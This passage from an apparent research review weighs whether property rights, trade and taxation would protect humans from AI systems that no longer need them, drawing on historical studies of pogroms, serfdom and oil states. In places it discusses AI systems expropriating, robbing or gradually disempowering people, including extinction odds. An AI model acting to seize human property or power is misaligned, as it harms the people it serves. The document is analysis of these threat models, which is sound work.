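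Filan also suspects that advanced AI systems will organise themselves in ways that people can't understand or take part in. Assadi answers that a man selling ice cream on a beach might not understand Amazon's corporate structure even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't rob him. Filan thinks this shows that few differences in sophistication matter, not that none ever will. Amazon would also face punishment for stealing the man's cart, so we can learn little from his safety about what Amazon would do if it ran the police.

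### How people treat animals

People take what they want from animals without worrying about setting a precedent. Assadi's first explanation is that animals can't understand an offer. He cites Grace's suggestion that we would pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if we could explain the job to them. AI systems will be able to talk to us, so they can include us in any arrangement simple enough for us to follow.

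Filan replies that a pig can understand not wanting to die, and we kill it anyway. Assadi says that animals don't respect each other's lives either, so there is no shared rule for us to break. But as Filan points out, Assadi's argument doesn't rely on the victim's good behaviour. In his argument, AI systems spare humans because they fear what stronger AI systems might do to them. By the same logic, people should spare pigs for fear of what AI might do to people.

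Assadi concedes that this isn't happening. He says that most people have never thought about how future AI systems might treat them, whereas AI systems will know from the start that successors are coming. He wonders whether he should become a vegetarian again. Filan thinks vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. Most people in the field still eat meat, even though they expect stronger minds to arrive, perhaps within their lifetimes. They may doubt that AI systems would copy the way we treat pigs, but an AI system could likewise doubt that its successors would copy the way it treated us.

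### One breach, and smaller takings

If there are many AI systems, more of them have a stake in the law, but more of them could also break it. Filan supposes that each system has a 0.5% chance of robbing some humans. If 200 systems decided independently, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did it, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning". He hopes AI systems would police each other, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan notes that President Andrew Jackson backed the settlers and would have been hard to police.

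Assadi's argument is also mainly about total expropriation. He accepts that an earlier American policy of pressing Native Americans to give up most of their land made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. AI systems could do something similar to people without alarming each other.

They could even do it with a law that treats everyone alike. Suppose every landowner had to pay a tax equal to what the most productive user would pay in rent. A family whose flat could hold racks of computers would soon have to sell it. AI systems that used their land productively could easily pay the tax, so they would have no reason to see the family's loss as a threat.

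### Assadi's conditions and his odds

Assadi's plan works only if someone has a reason to build AI systems that keep their own wages. He expects developers to train systems that choose to pay back their training costs, which would reward progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Filan objects that a developer who could do that could also train systems that would never rob anyone. Assadi replies that later systems' values may drift from those of the first ones, and that property rights would still protect people then.

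Assadi also accepts that AI has to improve gradually enough for the systems to come to depend on existing property law before they can do without it. Humans and AI systems have to live under one legal system, and there must be many AI systems at different levels of ability, because a single system that could do everything for itself would not have to consider how others might react. He also assumes that AI systems won't particularly hate humans.

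Assadi worries most about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above one, progress speeds up. Assadi thinks there may be about an even chance that it has been above one recently. But the supply of chips and data was also growing during that time, and an explosion would happen too quickly for anyone to build many more chips. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

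Assadi puts the risk of extinction, human slavery or something similar at 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are rough guesses, but even by his own estimates, AI property rights would leave about half the risk in place.

### Slow loss without theft

Human owners could lose most of the economy even if no AI system took their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares them with the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was the main form of capital. Although they seemed ideally placed to own the factories and railways too, within a century or two they had become minor players at best, in many countries without being overthrown.

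Millidge explains that the new fortunes came from new kinds of capital. An industrialist could buy one factory with a small loan and use the profits to buy the next, so he never had to give the old landowners a large stake. Landlords also knew much less than he did about what a factory on their land could earn, so they couldn't charge him the full value of the site.

Investors today can try to avoid the aristocrats' fate by diversifying, but an index fund mostly holds established companies, and much of the growth happens in new firms that ordinary investors can't buy into. If AI systems founded and ran the new firms and could keep part of the profits, they would build up capital of their own.

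Even a small leak of this kind adds up. If the original owners lose a fixed part of their share of the economy in each round of growth, then:

share left after n rounds = (1 − part lost each round)ⁿ

If the owners lose 1% of their share each round, they have half the economy after about 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. A round is roughly the time it takes for new capital to replace the old, so faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Millidge thinks the real loss is much bigger, since established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they lost half of their share each round, they would have 0.1% of the economy after ten rounds.

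Owners can get richer even as their share of the economy falls. If they lost 1% of their share each round while the economy grew by 5%, the economy would be about 29 times as large after 69 rounds. They would own half of it and be more than 14 times as rich as when they started. If they lost half their share each round, though, the economy would have to double every round to keep their wealth level.

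Barnett expects full automation to make most people richer. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people lose much of their relative wealth and influence but keep their rights and live alongside AI systems without violence. Millidge agrees that living standards may well rise while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

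An owner who is 14 times as rich can afford far more of whatever machines make cheaply. But if the price of land rises 29-fold, as fast as the economy, she can buy only about half as much land as before. On the other hand, a smaller human share of wealth would give AI systems less reason to rob humans, because they would have less to gain and more of their own to lose.

Millidge and Assadi reach opposite conclusions about what to do. Assadi wants AI systems to own property so that they have a stake in the law, while Millidge wants to stop anyone creating independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, because wealth would flow to them. Assadi thinks that if we build AI systems at all, they will come to control most property almost regardless of what else we do.

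### People who own almost nothing

Even secure property law does not protect people who own no property. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss these people in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argues that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns.

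Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, likewise says most studies find that firms can't easily substitute capital for labour. But robots can swing the extra hammers, so the income would go to whoever owns the machines.

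Many people own no capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares that households hold in public companies, while the poorest half own 1%. Much of poorer families' wealth is in their homes, and an ordinary house near Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Small investors also can't easily buy into private firms, which have grown from 8% to 19% of American corporate capital since 2000.

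Poor countries would be in a similar position. They have been catching up by importing machines that make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect the catching up to slow or stop once the machines no longer need workers. Income from natural resources wouldn't make up for this soon, since it is only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

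Their main remedy is a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because capital can move between countries. When investments earn 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into the lower-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country. At 100% a year, it would take one year.

A tax like this takes property from some owners and gives it to people who produce nothing. Trammell and Patel think governments might be able to do this without setting a dangerous precedent, because most people see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. AI systems with savings might not make that distinction, and Assadi's argument relies on those systems to defend owners.

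Zvi accepts most of this reasoning but thinks it skips the hardest problems. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will still own the capital, that property rights will hold, and that a government people control can collect the tax. If AI systems can own capital, Zvi expects them to end up with nearly all of it because they would be the best investors. He cares much less about inequality itself, and says he would happily live on $10 million a year while other people owned galaxies. A very small tax would keep everyone alive in comfort, but he says any such payment is charity once people have no leverage.

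Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some leverage even if nobody needed their work, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. A commenter on their essay disagrees, arguing that biological weapons, the essay's example, mostly endanger people and would threaten a state less as machines took over its work. The commenter adds that a state that did feel threatened would have a reason to want fewer people.

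*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that voters might also keep control because power could be so divided among AI companies and other groups that no coalition could overthrow the government. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today might then support taxing rich people who no longer do any work.

### Courts, enforcement and control of managers

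Even if courts and police enforce an owner's title, she still needs some control over the people or machines that run the company. Otherwise they can reinvest every dollar of profit forever, and her claim on the profits will never give her money for food.

Millidge thinks owners' control is already weak. Managers know the business and care about it every day, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would know even more and work much faster. He therefore expects people to lose practical control of the economy well before they lose legal ownership of it.

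Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that might help, called an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers on to other AI systems. Without the certificate, no AI system could legally spend the A-corp's money or sign anything for it.

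The certificate would let a court trace each action to a human owner who might be liable. It would also let courts punish AI systems directly. An AI agent can copy itself or vanish, which makes it hard to identify the one that did the harm, but a court could confiscate the A-corp's assets, including the computing power its managers need to pursue their goals. Managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to lose their money and disappear.

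States could build much of this on existing law. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software. Arbel and colleagues would add a public registry and require businesses to check an AI agent's credentials before dealing with it, much as banks check their customers. The registry would separate AI agents from everyone else, which is the kind of boundary Grace warned about. Human ownership of every A-corp would blur that boundary, however.

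Human ownership also gives AI systems less reason to defend property. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down. They think a sensible owner might instead let successful AI managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But managers who depend on an owner's generosity have less to lose from the collapse of property law than they would if they owned their savings outright, as Assadi proposes AI systems should.

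Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that successful A-corps could gradually push people out of power. They argue that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and that people could still vote for stricter rules. They also expect A-corps that profit from a stable legal order to help stop any that break the law. This help may be necessary, because a court's order to seize a company's assets works only if banks and data centres carry it out. If other A-corps ran the banks and data centres, they would need a reason to obey the order.

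## Statistical studies of minorities and workers whose economic usefulness changed

Economists have studied minorities and workers whose usefulness to stronger neighbours changed over time or differed from place to place. This evidence is indirect, because no one has yet seen how an AI-run firm would treat people it no longer needed. None of the people studied became completely useless, so the studies test only part of the claim that trade protects people. They are better evidence than individual cases because they compare hundreds or thousands of places, including many where nothing dramatic happened.

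### German cities after the Reformation

In late medieval Germany, the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest but let Jews do it, and guilds kept Jews out of many other trades. Moneylending became the main occupation of Germany's Jews. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestants tolerated lending at interest and promoted schooling, which lenders needed. Each territory took its ruler's religion, so Jewish lenders faced new Christian competitors in Protestant cities but largely kept the business to themselves in Catholic ones.

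*Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (Becker and Pascali, 2019) uses the split between Protestant and Catholic cities to test whether Jews were safer where their neighbours needed them. The data cover 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700 and count a pogrom if a city killed or expelled Jews at some point in a given century, which happened in 13% of cases. The study compares changes in cities that became Protestant with changes in those that stayed Catholic, so any lasting difference between the two groups cancels out. After the Reformation, the risk of a pogrom rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones.

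The shift appeared only in cities where Jews had lent money before 1500, and it was especially large in those that also relied mainly on trade. In these trading cities, the share of Protestant cities with a pogrom in a given century rose from about 30% to 40%, while the Catholic share fell from 40% to 10%. Most of the difference therefore came from Catholic cities becoming safer. Pogroms were becoming rarer across Germany, for reasons that Becker and Pascali's theory doesn't explain, and Jews who lost their niche missed much of the improvement.

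Even in Catholic cities, being needed gave Jews only limited protection. Rulers often expelled them and invited them back a few years later. Jews also paid special taxes for protection. Because frightened people would pay more, rulers had a reason to let poorer townspeople attack them occasionally. Before the Reformation, pogroms were more common in cities with known Jewish lenders than in other cities. Becker and Pascali explain that many of the other cities had no Jews yet, and that the cities with lenders were larger and had bigger Jewish communities.

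The most serious rival explanation is Martin Luther's hatred of Jews. He urged rulers to burn synagogues and drive Jews out, and Protestants may have done as he urged. Becker and Pascali point out that the other main reformer, John Calvin, was less hostile to Jews and more tolerant of lending. If preaching had caused the violence, the violence should have risen more under Lutheran rulers than under Calvinist ones. It rose more under Calvinist rulers, but the difference was rarely statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence against the preaching explanation. Luther also attacked Jews specifically as moneylenders, which makes religious hatred hard to separate from business rivalry. Schooling, war and city size don't explain the shift, as far as the records can measure them.

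The German study is hard to apply to AI mainly because Jews in Protestant cities became rivals as well as less necessary. A Christian lender could win customers by getting rid of a Jewish one. An AI-run firm would gain nothing by driving out human workers who already cost more than its machines, so it would lack this motive for violence. It might still compete with people for land and energy, but we can't infer from the German study what would happen if that were the only rivalry left.

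### Lenders and grain traders in the Russian Empire

In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) studied mob attacks on Jews between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western region to which the Russian Empire confined most of its Jews. They found that Jews were in more danger where they did more of the lending. The law kept Jews out of farming in most of the Pale. They made up 11% of its population, but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders.

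Grosfeld and her co-authors divided the Pale into 576 squares, half a degree on each side. They studied whether pogroms became more likely when crops failed, when grain prices rose, and during political turmoil, such as after a tsar's assassination, a lost war or a revolution. In an average square, the chance of a pogrom in any one year was 0.5%. Economic trouble didn't raise that chance in politically calm times, and even the great famine of 1891 set off no pogroms.

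When turmoil coincided with a local crop failure and high grain prices, the estimated chance of a pogrom ranged from zero where Jews held their smallest share of lending and trading jobs to 12.5% where they held all of them.

Grosfeld and colleagues explain this by how debts worked. After a bad harvest, a lender would commonly forgive a peasant's debt or let him pay later, to keep his business in future years. During political turmoil, the peasant might soon be in the army, or back in serfdom if the new tsar restored it. Lenders couldn't count on future business, so they demanded immediate repayment from people who had no money, and violence followed. In the terms of the trade-or-take inequality, d, the value of the future, fell, while g need not have fallen, because the lenders could still provide a useful service.

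Pogroms were no more likely where Jews dominated trade in goods other than farm produce, although these traders were apparently no poorer than those who sold farm produce. This is evidence against the traditional explanation that peasants made Jews scapegoats for their misfortunes, since scapegoating shouldn't have depended on what work Jews did. Criminals going unpunished during turmoil doesn't seem to explain the first two waves of pogroms either, because the state could punish attackers then and usually did. Law enforcement collapsed after the 1917 revolution, and Grosfeld and colleagues accept that this made the last wave worse.

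Grosfeld and colleagues had no event like the Reformation that changed who did the lending. If Jews had tended to become lenders in places where they were already hated, moneylending would appear to cause violence that had another cause. The researchers checked for this using earlier violence and the places where antisemitic books were printed, and found no sign of it. These are rough measures of hatred, so the causal claim is less certain than the correlation between moneylending and violence.

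The German and Russian results are more compatible than they first appear. Specialising in different work keeps two groups from competing, which helps in ordinary times. But a minority that specialises in lending is owed money by people who may be unable to pay. The vulnerable people in the Pale were creditors, unlike Leeson's African villagers, who were safer because they were debtors.

People who lived on interest from AI-run firms would also be vulnerable creditors. They would have less to offer their debtors than the Jewish lenders did, since a peasant who spared his lender might get another loan the following spring.

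### Indian ports after their trade advantage ended

The best statistical evidence that peace can outlast its original incentive comes from India. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had a large advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean. The pilgrimage to Mecca created the world's largest textile market, which only Muslims could enter. Hindus in Indian ports couldn't copy such a large trading network, and they couldn't steal it because it consisted of contacts and trust in distant cities.

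In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) argues that this made the ports unusually peaceful. Muslim traders could also trade elsewhere, and any Muslim could follow the pilgrims and start trading. Competition among them kept prices down, so Hindus shared in the gains and had less reason to resent or rob a few rich merchants. A Muslim cleric who described the ports of south-western India in 1528 thought it remarkable that Hindu chiefs treated Muslims so well even though they were less than a tenth of the population.

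European ships then broke into the trade, and Muslims had lost their advantage by the early eighteenth century. Jha compared riots between Hindus and Muslims in 59 medieval port towns with those in other towns with similar locations and histories. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports had about a fifth as many riots. Around 10% of them had any riot, compared with about 40% of the other towns. The old ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, which would normally suggest more violence. Between 1950 and 1995, they still had only about half as many riots as similar towns.

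Muslim traders may, however, have chosen ports where people were already tolerant. Jha therefore also compared towns by whether they lay beside a natural inlet on the medieval coastline. Ships needed shelter from the monsoon, so towns beside inlets were more likely to become ports, however tolerant their people were. This comparison also suggests that ports had fewer riots, but most of its estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

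Three other comparisons are more convincing. Thirteen of the old ports had silted up by 1901, so their ships and money had gone, but they were still more peaceful than other towns. Ports that were active in 1907 were no more peaceful than inland towns unless they had also been medieval ports. Towns on medieval overland routes, where Hindus could compete with Muslim traders by carrying goods in short stages, were if anything more prone to riots. So neither being on the coast nor trade in general seems to explain why the medieval ports were more peaceful.

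### What kept the ports peaceful

Jha attributes much of this peace to new incentives that replaced the old one, although the character reading of gentle commerce, on which trade changes people themselves, would also explain it. In many ports, Hindus and Muslims kept doing different kinds of work that both groups found useful. In a 2005 household survey, Muslims were about 18% of the urban population in districts governed from old ports, but close to 40% of the small traders. In other towns, they were more often craftsmen and labourers, who were more likely to compete with Hindus.

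Surat, a port in Gujarat, has long been a centre for the Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Hindu converts. Their religious leader has a say in members' choice of work, and many sell hardware or other goods that higher-caste Hindus traditionally avoided selling. One Bohra recalled that when his brother, who ran a struggling hardware shop in Mombasa, asked permission to sell food instead, the leader told him to stay in hardware. Bohras also pay for clinics that treat everyone, and help their neighbours after disasters.

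Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, developed as a seat of Muslim rulers, where Hindu and Muslim weavers competed for the same patrons. It has a similar proportion of Muslims and was Gandhi's headquarters. In 2002 it had 24 days of rioting, in which more than 324 people died.

Trust may have survived too, as well as self-interest. In the early 2000s, a rumour spread in India that the polio vaccine was a way to sterilise Muslim boys. Muslims in most towns were more likely than Hindus to refuse the vaccine, but in old port districts they were about as likely as Hindus to accept it. This suggests real trust, though better local organisations could also explain it.

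One of Jha's interviews suggests that non-Muslims could learn to trust one Muslim group without becoming tolerant of Muslims in general. A man in Surat said that an apartment building in a mostly non-Muslim area had refused to rent to him because he was Muslim, then welcomed him on learning that he was a Bohra.

The evidence from the ports supports the idea that people should build protective institutions while both sides still need each other, because such institutions can last for generations. But the Muslims of Surat remained workers, customers and, after independence, voters. When one trade failed, they found something else to sell, which people outcompeted at everything couldn't do. Most of the old ports had also had at least one riot by 1995, and several had their first after 1980.

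### Labour scarcity and serfdom

The three studies of minorities concern traders and lenders, but studies of serfdom show more clearly what can happen to people whose work is badly needed. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce. Free workers there can demand high wages, so a landlord has more to gain by forcing them to work for less.

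The Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century made labour scarce across much of Europe, which seemed to offer a test of Domar's argument. Landlords in eastern Europe tightened serfdom, as the argument predicts, but serfdom declined in western Europe. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that a similar loss of people could hardly explain both outcomes on its own.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a model that allows for both. An employer can spend money on what they call "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, from armed guards to friendly judges. Leaving aside punishments for poor work, the worker will accept a job if it pays at least:

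lowest acceptable pay = outside option + cost of effort − harm threatened for refusing

Suppose a worker could get 8 elsewhere, and the job takes effort that she values at 2. She won't take it for less than 10. If the employer can threaten her with a harm of 5 for refusing, she will take it for 5, so he gains from making the threat whenever it costs him less than 5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the harm to workers always outweighs the employers' gain, but the employers don't bear that harm.

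In the model, an employer rewards workers for success, so he has to pay more often when they work harder. A threat that lowers pay is therefore more useful to him when he wants more effort. As a result, more productive employers use more force, and a worker may be worse off with a productive employer than with a less productive one. We would expect the reverse in an ordinary labour market.

A shortage of workers has two opposite effects on coercion. With fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and force becomes more profitable. But scarcity can also improve a worker's alternatives. If a nearby town is short of labour, she can run away to a decent job there, and the landlord needs a bigger threat to keep her. In the model, she is then less productive for the landlord, so force is less worthwhile. Coercion increases only if the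 effect on prices outweighs the effect on her alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the first effect was stronger in eastern Europe. Western Europe had more and larger towns, where serfs could hope to find work.

In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) tested Domar's idea with thousands of records of the work that Estonian serfs owed their lords. Plague struck Estonia in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12, and the last outbreak cut the population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Deaths varied greatly between manors, and this variation was unrelated to earlier differences between them. Where more people died, lords demanded substantially more labour from the survivors, especially where serfs had few alternatives. Most serfs had nowhere else to go, because a German-speaking elite controlled access to the towns and cooperated in returning runaways.

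War is the obvious rival explanation, because each plague came with one. But the wars differed, and the local variation in deaths makes it easier to separate the plague's effects from those of events that affected the whole country. Raster also cites work by Klein and Ogilvie on Bohemia, where serfs owed more labour in villages with more land per worker. By contrast, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a finding that European colonisers more often set up forced labour where people were plentiful. Labour scarcity doesn't always lead to coercion, and the Estonian result is best read as evidence that it can when people can't leave.

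### Needed but unable to leave

The survivors in Estonia suffered because lords needed their work. A lord had no reason to chase a runaway whose work was worth nothing. The Jewish merchants Montesquieu described were likewise in danger because princes wanted their money, until they could move it. A strong party that needs something can treat the person who has it well, or use force if that is easier. Usefulness makes good treatment more likely only when the useful person can refuse or leave.

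Employers have used milder forms of force on workers who were neither slaves nor serfs. INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor* recounts that breaking an employment contract was a crime for British workers until 1875. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied what happened under these laws when demand for labour changed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write that the results support the view that employers use more coercion when they need workers more.

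Employers can also try to take away workers' alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler) examines 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Freed people could refuse plantation work and instead farm small plots on land they didn't own. In the paper's model, planters profit by getting the government to evict and jail these squatters, because people without a plot will work for less.

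Full automation would remove this motive for force, but the years before it could be more dangerous. If only a few tasks still needed people, workers who left those jobs would have few alternatives, like Estonian serfs. Unlike in Estonia, though, many unemployed people would probably want those jobs, and employers gain less from forcing workers to stay when replacements are easy to find.

Forcing people to work would be most profitable when they have rare abilities. But it might work badly even then. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect workers to avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to an employer who coerces them. Modern law also forbids most forced labour, but doesn't stop all of it. Raster cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

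A public income large enough to live on would let people refuse bad work, much as having a plot of land let freed people in the West Indies refuse it. Employers who still needed human labour would therefore have a reason to oppose such an income, even if somebody else paid the tax that funded it.

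## Evidence from states that do not depend on their citizens' work

A public income lets people refuse bad work only while the state keeps paying it. Property and contracts also depend on the state. Governments have looked after people partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems could fill all these roles, a government might need its citizens as little as an AI-run firm needs human workers.

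### How states come to need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence firms and governments both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and simply because firms and governments can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than votes or boycotts, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of output for more than a century. American firms therefore mostly use people's work to make things that people want.

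A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a selfish reason to keep them educated and healthy. Suppose a child's schooling costs the state $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $150,000 and makes a profit. If cheap AI cuts the gain in earnings to $200,000, the state gets back only $60,000. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school, even though the schooling was still worth twice its cost.

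Governments also depend on soldiers who can refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Judges and officials can soften a harsh law when they apply it. Robot soldiers and automated courts and offices would remove these checks, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money for lobbying, while the workers have less to give to unions and political parties. The tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when an army buys autonomous weapons because its rival has them, or a tax office automates to save money.

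If the government taxes AI-run firms and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages. But this can also make them more dependent on the government, which no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have then lost economic influence over the state, while the state has gained it over them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast or how far it would go. Rulers have also had reasons to mistreat people whose work they depended on, such as the serfs of Estonia. A state that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to school them, but also less reason to conscript them or stop them from leaving.

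### AI income as the new oil income

Some governments already get much of their money without their citizens' work, mostly by selling oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses these states to predict what AI would do to the rest of the world. Its title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

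Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Oil weakens the financial reason. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil needs roads to the port and guards for the wells, but better schools won't earn him anything. If AI makes governments and companies everywhere less dependent on people for money, Drago and Laine expect them to stop investing in people.

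Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries. He also still needs people to staff his ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could also do those jobs. Governments might also hesitate to tax AI companies to pay for a basic income, for fear of falling behind countries that didn't.

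*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines how a rich elite would act if people lost their bargaining power to AI. The essay deliberately explores a worst case, which Carvalho considers possible rather than likely. Carvalho argues that elites accepted mass schooling and public healthcare because industry needed skilled workers and because riots and strikes disrupted production. In the essay's scenario, AI removes both reasons, so elites have an incentive to dismantle public education and pensions, and no incentive to support a basic income.

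Carvalho thinks even feudalism may look humane by comparison. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, so he lived among people he had obligations to. A family with enough robots could produce its own food, clothing and entertainment and never meet anyone poorer. It might also pay little tax. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its payroll and whatever it buys. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its house, there would be no sales or wages to tax. A government could still tax the land and the robots, but it would have to be strong enough to collect.

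The prediction relies on elites acting together and caring mainly about their material interests. But owners who fear each other may still want allies among the public. Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would restrain owners, because people who live entirely apart are less likely to feel that they belong to the same nation. That is plausible, but no such society has existed, though oil states provide some data.

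### What oil did to democracy

Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But oil-rich countries differ from others in their history, religion and neighbours, and any of these could be the cause. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. If oil keeps dictators in power, Venezuela, for example, should be less democratic in periods when it relies more on oil.

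Haber and Menaldo's data covered 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. They measured democracy with the Polity score, a standard rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight fitted the resource curse. In 19, democracy tended to be higher when resource income was higher, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They found no curse in their larger statistical models either.

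Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had strongly inhibited democracy since about 1980. They argue that the earlier study missed this partly because it assumed that oil had the same effect for two centuries. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies captured most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rentier state theory is about governments that receive the oil profits, so most of the 207 years in Haber and Menaldo's data don't test it.

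The difference between the periods is visible in the yearly chance that a country made the transition to democracy:

| Period | Definition of an oil producer (yearly oil income per person) | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | over $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | over $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | over $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | over $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

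At the 1981–2002 rates, using the $100 definition, a country without much oil would have about a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with about 29% for an oil producer.

Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo mostly compared oil countries with their own past. Those countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster over the same years, so oil may well have slowed democratization.

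Comparing countries brings back the problem that Haber and Menaldo wanted to solve, so Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's model, which controls for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide events in each year. Their only important change was to let oil's effect differ before and after a chosen date. Oil's effect on democracy in the later period was negative and statistically significant for every date they tried from 1982 to 1990.

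The size of the effect depends on the date of the break. In one version of the model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point if the break came in 1980 and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think these models understate the effect, because other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

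They also concede they can't prove that control of the oil money caused the change. Much of Latin America and eastern Europe became democratic in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with oil, and the model can only roughly account for such regional waves. Still, Ross (2013) reviews the wider research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

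Oil didn't clearly help dictators while private companies took most of the profits, but it did once governments had the money. Most plans for a basic income would have governments live largely on taxes from AI firms, which would make them more like the oil states of the 1980s than those of the 1950s. Leaving the profits with the firms wouldn't necessarily be safer, since the firms could use the money to buy political power.

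### Norway, Oman and the Gulf

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That fits the finding that oil mainly protects existing dictatorships. It is encouraging for today's democracies, whose institutions would already be in place when AI arrived.

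Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite vast mineral wealth. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The objection is fair, but the comparison does show that reliance on resources doesn't determine how a country's people fare, because Congo's government gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share that Norway's gets from oil.

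Norway still depends on its citizens' work, though. They pay most of the non-oil taxes and staff the hospitals, courts and army. Norway's experience suggests that an established democracy can manage a large income that its people didn't work for, but we can't tell from it whether the democracy would last if the state needed nobody's work.

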